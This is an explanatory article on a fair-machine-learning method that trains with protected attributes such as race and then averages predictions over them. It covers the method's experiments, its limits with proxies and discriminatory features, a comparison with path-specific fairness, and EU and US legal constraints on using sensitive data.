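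When the data contained no discrimination, most of the constrained methods made the model worse. The only methods that did not bias it were ordinary training, the mixture and a method based on *envy-freeness* (no group should prefer the treatment another group gets). When the data contained discrimination, the mixture still predicted the fair decisions well as the correlation rose, while three other methods' predictions got worse.

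The simulated hiring data with hair length, which contained no discrimination, gave a similar result. The mixture scored 1, the best possible, and the envy-freeness method scored 0.997. Adjusting the outputs to satisfy equalized odds scored 0.33, and an approximate equalized-odds constraint during training scored 0.63. When the researchers tried to equalize false positive and false negative rates together during training, the model rejected every candidate.

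A simulation in the 2022 paper helps to explain such losses. The outcome depended on one legitimate feature that was correlated with the protected attribute. Grabowicz and colleagues added a second feature that had no effect on the outcome and gradually strengthened its correlation with the attribute. As they did so, the constrained models relied on the second feature more. This feature offset the group difference that came from the legitimate feature, so the models could use the legitimate feature more fully and still satisfy the constraint.

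In 1,000 simulated datasets with random weights and correlations, the mixture was much better than ordinary training for numerical decisions, such as interest rates, but only slightly better for yes-or-no decisions. The numerical data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design. The theorem did not apply to the yes-or-no decisions, because a logistic curve made the penalty's effect on the probability depend on the other features. With neural networks and more complex data, the mixture beat ordinary training without the attribute in 80% of the datasets with direct discrimination.

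Grabowicz and colleagues tested the method on photographs from CelebA, with half of the blond men in the training set falsely labeled "not blond." They used 5,548 images for training and 720 for testing, with equal numbers of blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women.

An image network has no input for gender, so the researchers drew colored boxes on the photographs, green for women and blue for men. After training, they gave the network each test photograph twice, once with each color, and averaged the two predictions, so they did not need to know the gender of anyone in the test images. The cross-loss of the averaged predictions and their gaps between men and women were close to those of a network trained on the correct labels.

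The boxes had to be large enough for the network to use them. Cross-loss fell until the boxes were about 10 pixels wide, then leveled off. With narrower boxes, the network presumably kept relying on cues such as face shape. A developer therefore has to check that a model uses the protected attribute it receives, because otherwise proxies can still do harm.

An established method that adjusts outputs to satisfy equalized odds had the smallest gaps in demographic parity and predictive parity, but the highest cross-loss. It did especially badly on blond people of both sexes. A developer who compared only those two gaps would have chosen the least accurate model.

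The mixture did so well here because of how the labels were flipped. The theorem does not explain the result, since flipped labels violate its additive assumption. A clearly blond person is recorded as blond with probability about 1 in the women's data and 0.5 in the men's. The average is 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the mixture still predicts blond. Hair color is usually easy to see, so few photographs fall in the range where the averaged rule is wrong. Creditworthiness and job performance are much harder to predict, so more people would fall in that range.

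### Experiments without fair labels

Grabowicz and colleagues also used two standard datasets, the COMPAS records of 7,214 defendants and the German Credit records of 1,000 borrowers. Nobody knows what the fair labels would be, so the researchers could measure only accuracy on the recorded labels and gaps between groups.

On German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute, the mixture had the highest accuracy and the smallest parity gap of the methods compared. On COMPAS, with race protected, it was among the most accurate methods but had a medium parity gap, while another method had a much smaller gap and far lower accuracy. With race and sex both protected on COMPAS, the mixture had smaller gaps in approval rates and false positive rates than either ordinary training or the subgroup method of Kearns and his coauthors. Its gap in predictive parity was slightly larger than under ordinary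 training.

The mixture performed about as well in these tests as a model trained without the protected attributes, so the tests provide no evidence that the extra step is worthwhile. The two may have performed similarly because the proxies were weak. Deleting an attribute does little harm when no other variable in the data can replace it.

In their 2022 experiments, Grabowicz and colleagues added an income dataset and an artificially biased version of COMPAS, from which they removed 500 favorable outcomes for African-American defendants. Most competing methods had smaller parity gaps than the marginal mixture but significantly lower accuracy. Without fair labels, the experiments cannot show which was better. The mixture's higher accuracy is an advantage if the recorded outcomes are right, but it could partly come from reproducing the bias.

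### When race stands in for a legitimate reason

The proof assumes that any effect the model attributes to race is discrimination. Suppose that no clerk discriminates and that rates depend on salary and savings, but the records omit savings. White applicants have more savings, so their rates are on average half a point lower than expected from salary alone, and non-white applicants' rates are half a point higher. The full model gives race a weight of 0.5, and averaging removes it. The averaged model then misses the fair rate by half a point on average in each group, which adds 0.25 to its squared error. Deleting race would add only 0.09, because neighborhood would get a weight of 0.4 and stand in for savings.

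Grabowicz and colleagues assume that there are no such unmeasured factors. In their view, legal systems judge developers by what they knew and intended, so courts may excuse a developer who used reasonable methods and got the causes wrong. But the predictions are less accurate even if the developer is not to blame. A better reply is that lenders generally may not use race as a stand-in for savings when deciding what to charge, and should record savings instead. The example still weakens the paper's claim that the method is safe to use on data without discrimination, because the method reduces to ordinary training only if the full model gives the attribute no weight.

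The lender should also train only on information the clerk could have known at the time of the decision. If the file includes an applicant's bank balance a year after the loan, that balance may depend on both the interest rate and race. A model that uses the balance can then give race a weight even if race played no part in the clerk's decision.

### When the features already contain discrimination

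Averaging over race removes only direct discrimination. Suppose an applicant's skills are worth a salary of $s$, but employers underpay non-white workers by 0.5 and overpay white workers by 0.5, so the actual salary is $x_1 = s - 0.5a$. A non-white and a white applicant who both have $s = 1$ then earn 0.5 and 1.5. Because each unit of salary lowers the interest rate by one point, the averaged loan model charges the non-white applicant one point more. A company that overlooks this could advertise its model as free of racial influence, a misuse that Grabowicz and colleagues warn about.

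Grabowicz and colleagues' remedy is to apply the method twice. The lender first trains a model that predicts salary from skills and race, and averages its predictions over race to get a corrected salary of $s$. The lender then uses the corrected salary in the loan model, which charges both applicants $\beta_0 - 1$. They suggest that the lender could also get a corrected salary from the employer, which is better placed to calculate it and has a legal duty not to discriminate.

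This version discards information about individuals. A non-white applicant with skills of 1 might earn 0.7, which is 0.2 more than the salary model predicts, perhaps because of overtime. The *counterfactual mixture* keeps this difference in three steps:

1. Subtract the predicted salary from the actual one, which gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.
2. Average the prediction over race, which gives 1.
3. Add the difference back, which gives a corrected salary of 1.2.

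The applicant then pays $\beta_0 - 1.2$ instead of $\beta_0 - 1$. The counterfactual version is more accurate because it doesn't treat everyone with the same measured skills as if they earned the same. But it needs the applicant's race to calculate the correction, and it can charge two people with the same salary different rates because of their race. That loses one of the method's main advantages and would probably raise the same legal objections as separate thresholds for each group.

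The mathematics does not determine which features to correct. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* similarly treats sensitive characteristics as determined outside the model. A lender might argue that underpaid workers really are less able to repay, and that it should not have to compensate for their employers' conduct.

### Comparison with path-specific fairness

An older method, *path-specific counterfactual fairness*, also corrects features that carry discrimination. The developer draws a causal graph and labels each path from the protected attribute to the decision as fair or unfair. The model then predicts the decision a person would have received if the attribute had taken a reference value, such as "white," along only the unfair paths.

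The counterfactual mixture replaces the reference value with an average. Grabowicz and colleagues object that the reference value is arbitrary, particularly for an attribute such as age that has many values. They show that in linear models the two methods' predictions differ only by a constant, and that the mixture's are closer to the recorded decisions.

Matching the recorded decisions more closely is a doubtful advantage when those decisions were discriminatory. Suppose again that the clerk adds two points for non-white applicants and nothing for white ones. Under the path-specific method, with "white" as the reference value, everyone pays $\beta_0 - x_1$, while under the mixture everyone pays one point more.

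| | Squared error on the records | Squared error if white applicants paid the fair rate | Squared error if the fair rate was halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific, reference value "white" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mixture always does better on the records, but which method does better on fair data depends on whom the clerk treated fairly. A developer who knows this should choose the reference value accordingly; otherwise, the average is a sensible default.

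The counterfactual mixture requires somewhat less causal knowledge because the developer doesn't need a complete causal graph. But they still have to decide which features race has unfairly influenced and model that influence correctly.

Both methods also raise the question of what it means to intervene on someone's race. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid it by intervening on proxies, such as a person's name or the languages spoken at home. The basic mixture avoids it by changing only an input to the model, which a developer can do without a theory of what race causes. But the lender faces the question again when it corrects salaries, because it has to estimate what people would have earned without discrimination.

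### European law on sensitive data

The lender can train with race only if it has data on race and may legally use it. European data protection law restricts the processing of *special categories* of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those who develop the systems or have them developed.

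The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the exception in July 2026 to include organizations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to its preamble, harmful bias can also arise from how an organization uses a system and from tools outside the high-risk category, such as some that score permit applications.

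The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now contains the exception. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the organization has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and strong security measures protect them.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
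- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the conditions are not new. For the organizations that the amendment added, the bias must also be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension allows these organizations to look for bias but does not require them to.

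The basic mixture seems to fit these conditions well, because the lender can delete the race data after training. A lender that retrains every year would have to justify collecting the data again. The counterfactual version fits badly, since it needs each new applicant's race. Article 4a doesn't prescribe a method, so a lender would still have to show that training with race was strictly necessary. Before the amendment, Ceccon and colleagues had complained that the rules completely failed to define how developers should detect and reduce bias.

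In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that processing under the wider exception remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the necessity test, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, concludes that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data.

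### American law and estimated race

American federal law has no general counterpart to Article 4a, and the rules vary by sector. For credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation have specific provisions on scoring models (Skanderson and Ritter, 2014, *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*). The regulation has long barred lenders from asking most applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages. A mortgage lender may therefore have the data this method needs, but a credit card company usually does not.

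A lender that has data on applicants' race may still not be allowed to train on them. Grabowicz and colleagues describe their method as compatible with existing legal systems because the finished model ignores race and still uses features that serve a business purpose. The basic mixture treats applicants with identical features identically. However, the lender uses race to set the weights on those features, and the Supreme Court held in *Ricci* that an employer can commit disparate treatment by changing a selection process because of race. A lender could argue that its case differs because it is removing a racial penalty rather than aiming for a particular racial result, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

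Some legal scholars want the law to encourage this kind of method. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that lawmakers could require firms to collect and disclose data on protected attributes, and to use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop limits on how much a variable may act as a proxy. Under its proposal, plaintiffs would have to find less discriminatory alternatives, provided they can get data for testing.

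A lender without data on race can estimate it. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved (2024)*, the most widely used method is BISG, which uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The lender could train with these probabilities in place of race and then average over them.

In the loan example, this works if the estimates are calibrated for people with the same features. Among applicants with the same salary, neighborhood and estimate of 70%, 70% must be non-white. The model can then attribute the penalty to the estimate and give neighborhood no weight. BISG does not use income, so its estimates may not be calibrated in this way. In a given neighborhood, high earners with a certain surname may be white more often than BISG predicts, and the model would then shift part of the racial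 penalty onto salary. The estimate must also contain information about race that the other features do not. If it were based on neighborhood alone, the model could not distinguish the effect of race from that of neighborhood.

Lenders that estimate race face a further problem if they want to enforce equalized odds. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data (2020)* shows that when features do not fully reveal group membership, estimates of race from those features alone give wrong error rates for each group, even with unlimited data. A lender can avoid this by also using whether the person repaid to estimate race, but it then needs some records that contain both race and repayment.
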